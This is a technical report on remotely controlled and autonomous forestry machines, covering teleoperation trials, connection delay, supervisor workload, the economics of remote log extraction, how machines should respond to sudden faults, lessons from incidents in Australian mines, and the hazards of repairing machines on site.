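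The machines were also fit for work only 75% of the time, compared with 85% for a conventional harvester and 90% for a forwarder. Besten could not work without a carrier beside it, so a delay to one machine could quickly stop the other. A conventional harvester can leave its logs on the ground and keep working. Moving several linked machines between sites was more expensive.

La Hera and colleagues blame joint-by-joint controls for the failure of both Besten and the eBeaver, a radio-controlled harvester for bioenergy wood. Boom-tip control has since made remote operation easier, but it would not have solved Besten's problems with waiting and moving costs. Bergkvist saw more potential in a manned harvester followed by driverless carriers, which resembles the arrangement AGRARSENSE later worked on.

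### Remote work in forestry today

Remote control over short distances is already a commercial product. In Sweden, some timber truck drivers load logs from the driving cab while wearing virtual reality goggles, as Lundbäck, Häggström and colleagues (2022) note in *The economic potential of semi-automated tele-extraction of roundwood in Sweden*. The drivers no longer have to climb up to a separate crane cab, and removing that cab lets the truck carry more timber.

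The best-documented examples over longer distances are tests. In November 2021, the forest company SCA and its partners operated a timber loader over 5G at a terminal outside Timrå, according to SCA's *Global premier for remote-controlled high-lift wheel loader over 5G*. The goal of the research project behind the test, Mid Sweden University's *Remote Timber*, which ended in August 2022, was for one operator to be able to serve several terminals.

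In October 2024, SCA tested a remote-controlled scarifier, a machine that prepares the soil for planting, with the driver in a cabin at a nearby turning area. Skogforsk still had to evaluate the driver's performance and workload. Demonstrations like this one do not show whether a regular service followed, so they are weak evidence of how much remote work contractors were buying in 2026.

Komatsu has also delivered a standard forwarder with a remote-control module to Skogforsk's laboratory outside Uppsala, according to Forest Machine Magazine's *The next step in the automation of forestry machines*. Researchers can connect their own systems directly to the module. Results from this forwarder should be easier to apply to contractors' machines than results from their earlier work, which used the Xt28, a full-scale prototype.

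### Patchy coverage

*Telekommunikation för fjärrstyrda skogsmaskiner* (Jönsson, Semberg and Rossander, 2022) describes tests of remote control of the Xt28 over Wi-Fi, a public 4G network and a local 5G mast. In the 4G tests, the operator sat in an office about 5 km from the machine. The researchers set the video to use 6 megabits per second, and the joysticks sent 50 messages a second.

Two 4G routers were tested on the forwarder. With only the slower one, the forwarder was impossible to drive, although the router's average bandwidth of 10.1 Mbit/s was well above what the video needed. The faster one averaged 15.2 Mbit/s and worked well by itself, but the controls sometimes froze. Using one router for the controls and the other for the video worked best, so that the video did not delay the joystick messages.

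The routers shared an antenna and a mobile operator, and they seemed to interfere with each other, so a second router does not guarantee an independent connection. A contractor who wants a backup should at least use another network and test both connections under load.

Local 5G worked about as well as Wi-Fi. The researchers placed the antenna 12 or 25 m above the ground and moved away until they lost contact. All the measurements with negligible data loss came from within 600 m of the mast. That range is enough for many clear-cuts, but logs in the Swedish economic study travelled up to 1,500 m to the roadside, so a mast at the landing would not always reach the far end. The researchers also expected dense forest and wet weather to shorten the range. A drone carrying the 5G equipment might help, and Skogforsk's *Troëdsson Forestry Teleoperation Lab* includes this option among its connections.

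### Delay

Skogforsk's *Remotely controlled forwarder crane with VR can be operated despite delays* (2024) describes a test of how much delay crane operators can tolerate. The operators moved two logs between marked points on the ground and positions in the Xt28's load space, from the cab and remotely with a VR headset. The remote system had a built-in delay of 100 milliseconds, which the researchers increased to 150 and 200 milliseconds.

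Performance was surprisingly similar in all these conditions. At 150 and 200 ms, operators said the crane sometimes felt stuck during quick adjustments. Between 200 and 600 ms, the crane became impossible to control normally. Skogforsk says the delay on a 4G connection is usually below 50 ms, which suggests that an ordinary mobile network is fast enough. However, the task was short and standardised, and did not include sorting logs or finding them under branches.

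Occasional long delays may be a bigger problem than the average delay. Jönsson and colleagues sent 200 test messages through the slower 4G router. The round trip took 21 to 51 ms for 199 of them and 138 ms for the other. The Xt28 resets its control signals to zero if messages arrive more than 100 ms late, so a long delay can stop the crane mid-movement. The researchers considered one disturbance every three or four minutes unacceptable for productive crane work.

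However, one late message is weak evidence of how often this happens. Disturbances could occur as often as every half minute or as rarely as every two hours, and the faster router produced no such delay in 400 seconds of testing. A contractor would need to measure the connection for several days at different sites before relying on it.

The next table shows how far a machine moves during a delay before it starts to brake. It uses AORO's driving speed of 2.3 km/h and, for illustration, a crane tip moving at 2 m/s.

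| Delay | What it represents | Forwarder | Crane tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | Built-in delay of the VR system | 6 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.2 seconds | Longest delay at which operators performed about as well as in the cab | 13 cm | 40 cm |
| 0.6 seconds | Upper end of the range in which normal control was impossible | 38 cm | 1.2 m |
| 2 seconds | Network delay plus the time a watching supervisor takes to press stop | 1.3 m | 4 m |

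In the last case, most of the two seconds is human reaction time. Removing the VR system's 0.1-second delay would shorten the crane's movement by only 20 cm. A better network therefore helps a person steering the crane much more than one waiting to stop it.

### Narrow and flattened views

The cameras at Skogforsk's laboratory work in pairs to give an impression of depth. They take 53 pictures a second through fisheye lenses with a 190-degree field of view, and the operator's display includes virtual mirrors. The view is wide but has limited detail. If a picture 1,920 pixels wide covers 190 degrees evenly, each degree gets about ten pixels, so a person 50 cm wide standing 30 m away would be about ten pixels across.

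Operators in the VR test could not judge depth as accurately as in the cab, and the crane occasionally appeared to jump by 1 to 2 m. AORO's grapple opens to 1.4 m, so an operator who trusted the picture during a jump could miss a log or hit the side of the load space. Showing the crane's measured position on the display would let the operator check the picture.

According to Lundbäck and colleagues, mining companies learned from remote loading that operators need assistance or automation for some of the work, as well as a video feed, to stay productive. On a forwarder, the computer could keep the grapple clear of the load space while the operator chooses which logs to pick up.

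### Missing vibration and sound

Operators in the VR test especially liked being free from vibration and noise, but both can also be signs of trouble. A remote supervisor without a microphone would miss the small noises that alerted operators in the Chalmers interviews.

Drone pilots have the same problem. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine people who had flown medium-sized or large drones. Each described one intervention they had started and another the drone's system had started. The pilots could not feel or hear the aircraft and had a poorer view than from a cockpit, so they depended mainly on their displays.

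In three of the nine interventions they started, pilots were dealing with a developing failure that the system had not yet reported. People can therefore spot some problems before the system reports them, even from a distance. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers asked for one event of each kind and excluded any that ended badly.

Four of the nine interventions that the system started involved failed air data sensors. This matters for forestry because a remote supervisor may have to decide whether the machine or its sensor is at fault without seeing either. A microphone near the hydraulic pump and a simple display of tilt and vibration would provide some independent evidence. The sound could come on only when the supervisor opens that machine's camera view, since the noise of five forwarders at once would be useless.

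### Slow recovery of attention

In *Understanding Challenges of Integrating Automation Solutions for Underground Mining*, Man, Åström and Ziobro (2022) studied remote operators at a Swedish mine. They interviewed six operators and two managers, and held a group discussion with seven employees. The mine was considering a shared workstation that could control machines from different manufacturers.

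One participant described being so focused that "you will miss small details". The researchers call this attention tunnelling and expect it to get worse when one person supervises several machines. Participants also found it hard to switch between tasks. Someone who moved from one manufacturer's loader to another's could briefly think they were still controlling the first one.

When an automated machine behaves unexpectedly, a person who has not been following it needs time to work out what is happening. Man and colleagues report that operators wanted an overview of all the machines and a detailed view of the one they were controlling. If a forwarder stopped, an alert could open the relevant camera and show the reason for the stop and the last ten seconds of video. This should help the operator understand the situation sooner, but a trial would be needed to measure how much sooner.

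The mine's operators also often had to leave the control room to inspect or repair machines, while colleagues watched their other machines. This works only if the colleagues have time. One participant said that "the whole idea falls apart" if people constantly have to go to the machines. The problem could be worse in forestry, where the next machine may be an hour's drive away.

These findings come from a small group at one mine, and some comments concern a workstation that did not yet exist. They are useful for deciding what to test, but they do not show how long a forestry supervisor needs to recover attention.

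### Loss of driving skill

Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* (2026) describes a much larger survey in shipping, with written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Many worried most about losing their own skills, which surprised the researcher Asbjørn Lein Aalberg. One respondent wrote that crews are becoming lazy because "they expect an alarm on absolutely everything". Many also wanted people to be able to override the automation and take manual control.

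The survey measured opinions, so it does not show how quickly skills decline. Forestry still has reason to take the concern seriously, since several of the six Swedish forest machine operators interviewed for *Skogsmaskinföraryrkets attraktivitet och utvecklingsmöjligheter* (Amrén, 2026) said it takes a long time to become good at the job.

Partial automation would affect some skills more than others. If forwarders drive themselves while people load them remotely, operators will keep practising with the crane but rarely drive. They will then have to take over when the ground becomes too difficult for the machine, which is also when driving is hardest for a person. Employers could reduce this problem by scheduling regular manual driving, including on soft ground and slopes.

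### What operators want from the job

Remote work could make recruitment easier by reducing travel and giving operators a normal workplace, but it could also drive some people away. Amrén's interviewees valued their freedom and being in the forest, and one said the best part of the job was not having to sit in an office staring at a wall. Their answers suggest that some operators would not want to work at a desk, although they were not commenting on remote control.

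*Design of a workstation for teleoperated forwarders* (Persson, 2020) distinguishes operators motivated mainly by working in the forest from those motivated by production and competing with themselves. The second group may find it easier to move to a remote room. A contractor could also have operators alternate between supervising remotely and working at the site. This would help them keep their driving skills and give the contractor somebody nearby when a machine needs hands-on help.

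### How many machines one person can watch

The share of a supervisor's time taken up by interventions is

*machines × minutes per intervention ÷ minutes between calls from each machine*

The time between calls runs from the start of one call to the start of the next. Intervention time includes the time it takes to understand the situation. Suppose each machine calls every 8 minutes and needs 3 minutes of help. Two machines would take up 6 of every 8 minutes, or 75% of the supervisor's time. Three would require 9 minutes of work every 8 minutes, which one person cannot do.

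The table also shows what happens if the interventions are shorter or the calls less frequent.

| Machines | Every 8 minutes, 3 minutes each | Every 8 minutes, 2 minutes each | Every 16 minutes, 3 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 38% |
| 3 | 113% | 75% | 56% |
| 4 | 150% | 100% | 75% |

Even when the result is below 100%, a machine may have to wait for help. With two machines, each needs the supervisor for 3 minutes out of every 8. If the calls come at random, there is about a 38% chance that the supervisor is already busy with the other machine. The second machine then waits about a minute and a half on average. This wait is acceptable for a missed log, but not for a hazard that requires a quick response.

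The formula also leaves out routine checks, breaks and the effort of switching between machines. An employer should therefore plan for well under 100% and test the chosen number with real supervisors. One unusually long intervention can disrupt even a generous plan. If the supervisor has to drive to a machine and is away for two hours, somebody else has to take over the other machines.

### The economics of remote log extraction

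Lundbäck and colleagues (2022) simulated ten forwarders that drove themselves to and from the landing, while a shared team of remote operators loaded and unloaded them. EU law would treat this loading as remote control, so the operators would do more than supervise. The study used data from about 1,100 Swedish logging sites and compared the costs with those of ten ordinary forwarders, each with its own driver.

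In northern Sweden, the cheapest arrangement had seven operators for ten forwarders and reduced costs by 7%. The work took 8% longer because machines sometimes had to wait for an operator. With one operator for ten machines, average productivity fell by 85% and the cost per cubic metre more than doubled.

The formula helps explain this result. An average load took 42 minutes, including stoppages, and an operator was needed for about 26 of them. Ten forwarders would therefore keep at least 6.3 operators busy. The seventh operator provides some spare capacity for stoppages and for times when several machines need help at once.

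Longer trips make this arrangement more attractive because the machines spend more time driving themselves. At distances above 500 m, five or six operators were enough, and the potential saving rose to as much as 15%. Similarly, loader operators in the Swedish mine judged their workload by how far the machines drove by themselves.

Lundbäck, Häggström and colleagues (2023) reversed the roles in *New configurations of the tele-extraction concept*, so that the crane worked automatically and people drove remotely. The table compares the results for northern Sweden.

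| What the remote operators do | Cheapest number of operators for ten forwarders | Potential saving |
|---|---|---|
| Load, unload and drive between log piles | 7 | 7% |
| Do all the driving, including between log piles | 5 | 10% |
| Drive only to and from the logging area | 4 | 18% |

Automating the crane saves more because loading and unloading take up most of the working time. This supports Lundqvist and colleagues' suspicion that the Swedish expert panel had underrated crane automation. But operators who drive between log piles must switch machines very often, and the simulation does not include the time they need to understand each new situation. If the automatic work took 50% longer than assumed, the saving in that arrangement would fall from 10% to about 2%.

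The estimated savings are also optimistic because both studies assume that the technology works, that radio delay causes no problems, and that all the logs are of one type. When the researchers increased loading and unloading times by a third in the 2022 simulation to allow for sorting, the saving fell from 7% to 5.3%.

The simulations use the same machine costs for remote and ordinary forwarders, so they leave out the extra sensors, radio equipment and operator workstations. A 7% saving is worth roughly $8 per machine hour, so the arrangement would lose money if the new equipment cost more than that. But a forwarder without a cab could carry more timber. In the 2023 simulation, increasing the load from 22 to 24 cubic metres reduced costs by another 4–5% in the cheapest arrangements.

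Stoppages are harder to judge. In the data from northern and central Sweden, they occurred after 68 minutes and lasted 10 minutes on average, although some were only phone calls or visits. If a supervisor had to handle only these stoppages, each machine would take up about 13% of their time, and seven would take up 90%. But Amrén's interviewees described changing burst hoses and making temporary repairs to broken cables, which nobody can do remotely. The simulations assume that stoppages would not be longer or more frequent without an operator on site.

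### Measuring the distance or time between interventions

The calculation depends on accurate figures for how often machines need help. Developers of self-driving cars often report the average distance or time between interventions. *Autonomous Forest Inventory with Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2024) reports the same measures for walking survey robots from the same European project as the SAHA harvester. The robots completed seven missions in Finland and the UK, while a safety operator followed each one with a remote control.

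Across all the missions, the operator intervened 36 times in 2,632 m, or once every 73 m. The rate ranged from no interventions in 234 m to seven in 301 m. Most interventions lasted about 15 seconds, and many were a small push to get the robot out of a dead end. Interventions on difficult ground took more than a minute. One robot became trapped in a wet area that its sensors had not detected, and the researchers had to interrupt the mission.

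Different ways of calculating the average distance between interventions can give very different results. One robot walked 270 m with two interventions, or 135 m per intervention. Mattamala and colleagues instead averaged the three stretches that it walked by itself, which gives 85 m. A contractor comparing two machines needs to check that both manufacturers used the same method.

A mission without interventions is also limited evidence that a machine is reliable. Even after 234 m without help, the true average could be as low as about 78 m between interventions. A manufacturer has to test over much longer distances before it can promise that a machine will seldom need help.

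Short interventions by somebody nearby can also give a misleading picture of remote work. On the longest mission, the robot walked by itself for 128 seconds on average between interventions. With 15 seconds of help each time, nine such robots would fill about 94% of one person's time. But the safety operator was already watching and knew what had gone wrong. A remote supervisor who took 45 seconds to understand the situation before helping would spend 96% of their time on just three robots.

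These figures give a sense of scale, but they cannot predict how often a forwarder will need help. In the example with calls every 8 minutes, a forwarder that only drove would work by itself for 5 minutes at a time and cover about 190 m at AORO's speed. The average extraction distance in northern Sweden is about 350 m, so the forwarder would need help nearly twice on a one-way trip.

Distance travelled is a poor measure for crane work, because the forwarder stands still while it loads. The number of interventions per 100 grabs and the time each intervention took would be more useful. The manufacturer should also count separately how often someone had to travel to the machine.

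An average does not show whether calls are spread out or clustered. The walking robots had many short stretches of about 10 m between interventions, so a supervisor could have a quiet period followed by several calls in a row. Forwarders at the same site may also run into trouble at the same time, since heavy rain softens every trail and covers every camera. A contractor should therefore plan the number of supervisors around the worst hour of the trial as well as the average one.

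## Responding to a sudden fault

Most calls to a supervisor can wait a minute or two, but a burst hose or a boom that keeps moving needs an immediate response, because a log that falls from 3 m reaches the ground in about 0.8 seconds. The machine has to reach a safe state before the supervisor decides what to do with it.

### From the first sign to a secured machine

The table gives a possible sequence for a forwarder. The times are illustrative.

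| Step | What happens | Who acts | Time after the first sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A reading crosses its alarm limit | Machine | 0.1 seconds |
| Stop or limit movement | The wheels and crane stop, or slow down if an abrupt stop would be dangerous | Machine | 0.5 seconds |
| Hold the load | Valves trap the oil in the crane's cylinders and the grapple stays closed | Machine | 0.5 seconds |
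| Secure against rolling or tipping | The parking brake engages, and the crane lowers its load if the ground below is clear | Machine | 1 to 5 seconds |
| Warn people nearby | The horn sounds and the lights flash | Machine | Together with the stop |
| Inform the supervisor | An alert shows the cause, the camera picture and the last few seconds of video | Machine | 2 seconds |
| Decide | Resume, withdraw or send someone | Supervisor | Minutes |

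Every step up to the warning must work without a human or a radio link. The machine should also send the alert automatically, but no earlier step may wait for a reply.

*An overview of current safety requirements for autonomous machines* (Tiusanen, Malm and Ronkainen, 2020) describes a farming standard for automatic steering on tractors. After a fault, the system switches off and returns control to the driver with a sound and a light. That is reasonable when the driver is already in the seat. An unmanned forwarder has no driver on board to take over, so it has to put itself in a safe state before it signals for help.

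The supervisor should resume work only if the cause is clear and no longer present. Withdrawing the machine makes sense if it can still drive safely and leaving it where it is would be worse than moving it, for example on a bog. In all other cases, someone has to go and look at the machine.

Under the EU Machinery Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2026), a supervisor can order a machine to a safe position only while its protective devices are working. A forwarder whose person detector has failed must therefore stay where it is until someone reaches it, unless the manufacturer has also equipped it for remote control.

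The Regulation lets a machine in automatic mode restart by itself if this creates no hazard, but ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition of the mining standard ISO 17757, requires an operator to act before the machine restarts if anyone has used one of its remote stop systems. The stricter rule is better for faults because the machine may be unable to distinguish a fault that has gone away from one that has only stopped showing.

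### Three kinds of stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power. Schneider Electric and wenglor's *Stop Category* both give the definitions, which come from a standard for electrical equipment. The forwarder examples show how the categories could apply to hydraulics.

| Category | How the machine stops | Forwarder example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, immediate power cut | The actuators lose power at once and come to rest uncontrolled | The pump pressure drops and springs close the crane's valves | The load jerks and swings, and no power is left to lower it |
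| 1, controlled stop | Power stays on until the machine has stopped, then goes off | The crane slows down smoothly before the pressure drops | The controls must still work during the slowdown |
| 2, standstill with power kept on | The machine stops under control and keeps its power | The crane waits over a pile while the camera takes another picture | A fault can set the crane moving again |

A stop in response to danger must be category 0 or 1, according to wenglor. EU law allows a machine to stop with the power on for operational reasons, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the standstill.

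Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that an emergency stop is a safety function that a person triggers with a single action, whereas the stop category describes how the machine comes to rest. The Regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards and does not let it replace them. The requirements for driverless warehouse trucks fit this ranking, since Tiusanen and colleagues list a minimum performance level of c for the emergency stop and a higher level, d, for the function that stops the truck for a person.

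The emergency stop should run on a separate system from the control software, as AORO's did, because a frozen program can't read a stop message. A typical design keeps a safety relay energised during normal operation. Pressing the button, breaking the wire or losing the stop transmitter's signal opens the relay, which cuts the pressure to the crane's valves and lets a spring apply the brake. A simple timer can delay the power cut by half a second to allow a controlled stop, but the power still goes off if the computer does nothing.

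Forestry's own standard, ISO 11850, gives little guidance on responding to a sudden fault. Weise (2011), in *Safety of forestry machinery*, criticised its final draft for not addressing emergency stop devices. The contents list in DIN's *Machinery for forestry* (2016) includes clauses on stopping the engine and on lowering attachments in an emergency, but none has "emergency stop" in its title. The next edition also excludes lifting operations, according to its abstract in ISO's *Machinery for forestry*.

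ISO 17757 requires a control that stops every machine under the supervisor's command. Where the risk assessment shows a need, it also requires a separate device that lets a person on site stop all machines within range. Suppliers should also state the expected and the longest delay before the brakes come on. A forestry contractor would do well to ask for the same two figures.

### When stopping is dangerous

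A raised load is the most common problem. If a crane tip moving at 2 m/s stops abruptly with the log and grapple hanging 1.5 m below it, the log swings about 75 cm past the stopping point in 0.6 seconds. Slowing the tip evenly over one full swing, about 2.5 seconds, would leave the log hanging almost still, but the tip would travel another 2.5 m. The abrupt stop is better if someone is standing 2 m away, but the smooth one is better for most other faults.

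If the machine starts to tip over, the manual for a Kesla timber crane tells the operator to lower the main boom at full speed and keep lowering it until the load is on the ground, because a sudden stop makes the machine more likely to fall. For illustration, a load descending at 1 m/s that stops within 0.2 seconds pulls on the crane about one and a half times as hard as the same load at rest. The manual also warns against lowering the load with the outer boom, which could swing it into the cab.

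The same manual tells the operator to press stop immediately if a hose bursts. In both cases the boom may be sinking and the machine may be leaning, but the right responses are opposite. An automatic system therefore needs to measure tilt and cylinder pressure separately before it chooses a response. EU law allows this, since an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary.

A crane can move even when its power is off. IMCA's *Uncontrolled movement of crane jib during inspection* (2008) describes an offshore case in which part of a crane slid about 30 cm along the deck under its own weight during an inspection, with the power off and nobody in the cab. The Regulation requires that loads not creep dangerously or fall, even if the power fails. In *Lifting equipment in forestry*, the British Health and Safety Executive also tells employers to prevent loads from drifting or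 falling freely.

A machine with locked wheels can still slide on a steep slope. It stays put on a 20-degree slope only if the friction coefficient between the tyres and the ground is at least 0.36, and the coefficient on ice is much lower. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Safety alert* reports serious injuries and deaths after forestry machines lost stability on slopes. If the brakes and steering still work, a forwarder may be safer continuing slowly to a level place than stopping at once. Somebody has to mark such places on the route before the machine sets off.

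If a harvester stops halfway through a trunk, the head should keep its grip, so the stop must not release the clamp pressure. If the clamp is sound and nobody is within a tree's length, finishing the cut is usually safest. Otherwise the machine has to keep holding the trunk and sounding its warning until an operator arrives.

In a fire, the engine and pump should stop so that they don't feed the flames with fuel and oil. But the fire suppression system, the horn and the radio need a power supply that keeps working after the shutdown. The Regulation lets a manufacturer choose between accessible extinguishers and a built-in system, depending on the hazards. An extinguisher on an unmanned machine is no use until somebody arrives, so a forwarder working alone in dry summer forest needs a built-in system. Under ISO 17757, the risk assessment determines whether that system starts automatically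 or by remote command.

### A burst hydraulic hose

When a crane hose bursts, the pressure on one side of a cylinder collapses and the boom may sink even though its control valve is shut. The leak detection that Nurmi and Mattila tested averages its readings over five seconds, which is too slow for a burst hose, so the machine needs a second rule that reacts to a sudden drop.

The automatic response is to close the valves and stop the pump. Otherwise, a pump that delivers 200 litres a minute would spray 100 litres of oil onto the ground, and perhaps onto a hot engine, in half a minute. A hose rupture valve limits how fast oil can leave the cylinder, but the excavator manual in ManualsLib's *Operating techniques* lists this valve as optional and says only that it slows the boom's fall. People must keep out of the danger zone until someone has dealt with the failure.

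The supervisor can check the camera and, if the ground is clear, order the machine to lower its load using the pressure left in its accumulator, a small store of pressurised oil, though the manual warns that there may not be enough pressure. The supervisor then has to send someone to replace the hose, because this can't be done remotely. Restarting the pump to fold the crane in pumps out the remaining oil and can leave the boom in a worse position.

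### A failed position sensor

When a sensor on a crane joint fails, its reading may jump by an impossible amount or stay the same while oil is flowing into the cylinder. Even small errors matter. With the tip 8 m out, an error of 5 degrees in the inner boom's measured angle puts the tip about 70 cm from its calculated position, which is half the width of AORO's open grapple.

The machine should stop the crane, shut its valves and reject the suspect reading instead of continuing with the last good one. It should not drive off either. The Regulation requires travel to depend on the safe position of parts that stick out, where this creates no other risk, and a forwarder that cannot locate its crane cannot confirm that position.

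The supervisor can compare the camera picture with the crane position on the display. If the two don't match, the supervisor can send a technician or, on a machine built for it, put the load down by remote control, moving one joint at a time. A loose connector can cause a wrong reading that later returns to normal, and people often carry on when it does. The supervisor should instead ask for a test movement over empty ground before allowing the crane near the load space again.

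### A crane valve that sticks open

A sticking valve can be recognised by movement without a command. Booms always shake a little after a stop, so the software should look for steady movement in one direction, for example more than 10 cm within a third of a second. A damaged cable can also cause movement without a command. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mobile crushing plant* (2011) warned that an electrical fault in the cable to a control valve could make the tracks of some mobile crushers move by themselves.

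Repeating the stop command does nothing if the valve is stuck. The machine has to cut the oil supply upstream by stopping the pump or closing a separate shut-off valve. If detection takes 0.3 seconds and the pressure takes another 0.2 seconds to drop, a tip moving at 2 m/s travels 1 m in that time.

Switching off the pump does not stop a boom that is sinking under its own weight, because the oil still runs out through the open valve. Only a load-holding valve mounted directly on the cylinder can stop that movement, and such valves can also fail. The Energy Institute's *Crane operations faulty valves cause uncontrolled load descent* describes an industrial crane that was carrying 10 tons when its rope slipped 1.2 m and the load hit equipment below. Investigators found check valves jammed open. The crew had ignored the alarms because they sounded so often.

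The supervisor should leave the pump off, check that nobody is near the crane and send a technician. The supervisor should not work the valve back and forth until it comes free, because the crane will then seem to work normally even though the dirt or damage that jammed the valve is probably still there.

### A lost radio link

A link has failed when expected messages stop arriving. The machine must then stop, secure itself and keep its lights and horn working, because they are its only remaining way to warn anyone.

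When the link drops, the supervisor sees a frozen picture, which looks the same whether or not the machine has stopped. They should assume that it is moving until someone on site or a second connection confirms that it has stopped. They can wait for the link to return, switch to another network or send someone. The most dangerous mistake would be for that person to assume that a stopped machine will stay stopped.

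### Two incidents in Australian mines

There appear to be no public investigations of accidents involving autonomous or remotely controlled forestry machines. This is weak evidence about their safety, because few such machines exist. La Hera and colleagues describe unmanned machines doing real forestry work as "quite rare". Mining has used driverless machines for longer, and its regulators publish accounts of what went wrong.

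In the first case, a trailer providing wireless coverage failed and two driverless trucks stopped, according to *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* (2021), a report from Western Australia's mining regulator, DMIRS. Staff believed the trucks had lost their connection and could not resume work, so they sent two operators to drive them away.

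In fact, the trucks were still connected. They had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost contact, and the system kept a safety bubble around them. As the operators were about to climb aboard, staff deactivated the last of the disconnected vehicles. The bubble disappeared, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way.

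The trucks had lights showing which mode they were in, but the operators did not notice them. DMIRS suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less aware of danger. The trucks also did not detect a person about to board.

A forwarder could easily restart by itself after a stop. If it waits for "area clear" messages from a drone, it would stop when the drone lost contact and drive on when it reconnected, possibly with a mechanic on the steps. The alert should therefore state whether the machine is waiting for something or needs a person to restart it. ISO 17757 also requires the machine to show visibly when it is in approach mode, in which it will not move until someone on board acts.

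NSW Resources Regulator's *Collision between semi-autonomous dozer and an excavator* (2019) describes the second case, a collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019. A trainee, working under instruction, was controlling three semi-autonomous bulldozers from one supervisor's station. The trainee had just switched to one dozer to find a fault when another reversed into a manned excavator.

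The system could not detect the excavator because the excavator lacked the dozers' positioning equipment, and a damaged boom sensor had disabled the other system that could have shown its location. An earth bank that should have separated the machines was missing. The dozer pushed the 120-tonne excavator about 1.5 m sideways and hit it several more times while moving toward its programmed position. The dozer stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when its tracks had been slipping for five seconds. The excavator operator was unhurt but could not get through on the radio at first because the channel was busy.

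A slip rule much like the one worked out earlier for a forwarder stopped the dozer, but only because the excavator was heavy enough to make the dozer's tracks slip. Slip is a useful sign of soft ground, but no manufacturer should count it as protection against collisions, because a person would not have been heavy enough to trigger the rule.

The mine had considered collision avoidance for manned machines before the accident and judged it not reasonably practicable. Afterwards, it fitted the excavator with a system that raises an alert when a dozer comes within 25 m and stops the dozer at 20 m. Everyone entering the area now carries a device that can stop all the dozers within 400 m. A portable stop like this would work well for workers at a logging site. The positioning system would work less well there because members of the public, such as berry pickers, do not carry transmitters.

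### What to log

Besides the records that EU law requires, the manufacturer and contractor need a log of their own for correcting the definition of abnormal behaviour. For each sudden fault, it should contain:

- the rule that triggered the response, its limit, the reading and the software version
- all signals from at least a minute before the trigger until the machine was secure, including those that stayed within their limits
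- the times of the first sign, the detection, the stop command, standstill, the alert and the supervisor's first action, all from the same clock
- the machine's mode, load, slope, ground and weather
- what the supervisor saw, chose and expected to happen
- what the technician found, including "nothing"

Weather is easy to leave out of a fault log. When two driverless trucks collided at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia, the mining company BHP had not applied its speed restrictions because the weather had changed suddenly, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. If the log omitted the weather, such a collision would look like a braking fault.

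The recorder also has to take readings often enough to capture a sudden fault. The FORWARD dataset has five readings a second, which suits ordinary work, but a crane tip at 2 m/s moves 40 cm between two readings. Fifty signals recorded 100 times a second for 90 seconds take up less than 2 megabytes without video. The recorder needs its own battery, because an emergency stop that cuts the power could otherwise erase the most important seconds of the recording.

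Stops that a person ordered without any alarm belong in the log too, as do near misses, because they are the best evidence of what the definition leaves out. At Wilpinjong, a log of triggered rules alone would have shown a slip fault and a dozer that stopped as programmed. Only the time of the first contact and the excavator's position show that the stop came 14 seconds late. The correction depends on what the log and the inspection reveal together:

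| Finding | Likely correction |
|---|---|
| The machine stopped and repeated inspections found no fault | Describe the context more narrowly or loosen the limit, if it does not protect people |
| A person stopped the machine before any alarm | Add the event to the definition, with a signal that would reveal it |
| The alarm came well after the first sign in the recording | Tighten the limit or shorten the waiting time |
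| The alarm was right but the stop made things worse | Keep the limit and change the response, for example by lowering the load before the power goes off |
| The machine resumed while someone was close to it | Require a person to order the restart |

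## Repairing the machine on site and returning it to work

A supervisor can stop a forwarder remotely, but somebody has to go to the machine to replace a hose or a broken saw chain, clear a stem jammed in the harvester head, clean mud off a camera or realign a laser scanner that a branch has knocked out of position. A second machine is usually needed to recover one that has sunk into a bog or tipped over.

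On-site repairs are part of normal logging. Bolding and colleagues note that cut-to-length machines need frequent, specialised maintenance, and Häggström and Bligård (2017) report in *Risker vid service av skogsmaskiner* that machine operators do much of it themselves. Taking the driver out of the cab therefore removes the person most likely to do a quick repair. Whoever comes instead may have to work in the dark, in deep snow or on a steeply leaning machine.

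Freeing a stuck machine can be particularly dangerous. *Olycka inom skogsbruk vid bärgning av skördare* (2010), an investigation by the Swedish Work Environment Authority (Arbetsmiljöverket), covers an accident at Hökensås in southern Sweden. A 17.5-tonne harvester sank into a wet strip that was not apparent from the vegetation, and a forwarder failed to pull it out with a 24-tonne strap. Five hours after the harvester got stuck, an excavator operator tried with the same strap, which was still attached to the harvester's rear tow hook. The hook snapped, flew into the excavator's cab and seriously injured the operator.

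A sign beside the hook gave its limit as 80 kN, or about 8 tonnes of pull. The manual allowed towing only from the front coupling or the rear swing arms, but the rear arms had sunk into the mud. People in the industry told the inspectors that machines get stuck all the time, but the inspectors found no documented and proven method for freeing them. One forestry school taught students to pull through pulleys fixed to trees, which lets people stay out of the line of the strap. The manufacturer of a driverless machine could fit a recovery point that stays above the mud, and the contractor could agree on a method before the job starts.

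### Breakdowns and injuries

Downtime figures rarely separate breakdowns from other delays. The 2012 evaluation of Besten in Sweden put the availability of ordinary machines at 85–90%. In the Czech Republic in 2015–2016, harvesters were operating for about 74% of an average shift and forwarders for 71%. The Czech figures are a poor measure of reliability because a machine in working order can also stand idle. Forest Machine Magazine's *How to reduce harvesting downtime* lists poor site layout, late fuel and communication failures among the other causes of downtime.

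Milburn (1998), in *Injuries on Mechanized Logging Operations in the Southeastern United States*, sampled insurance claims from 1996 and 1997 and found that maintenance and repair accounted for 19% of all injuries and 29% of those to machine operators. If operators spent 10% of their time on this work, a figure assumed for illustration, they would be nearly four times as likely to be injured during an hour of it as during an hour of other work.

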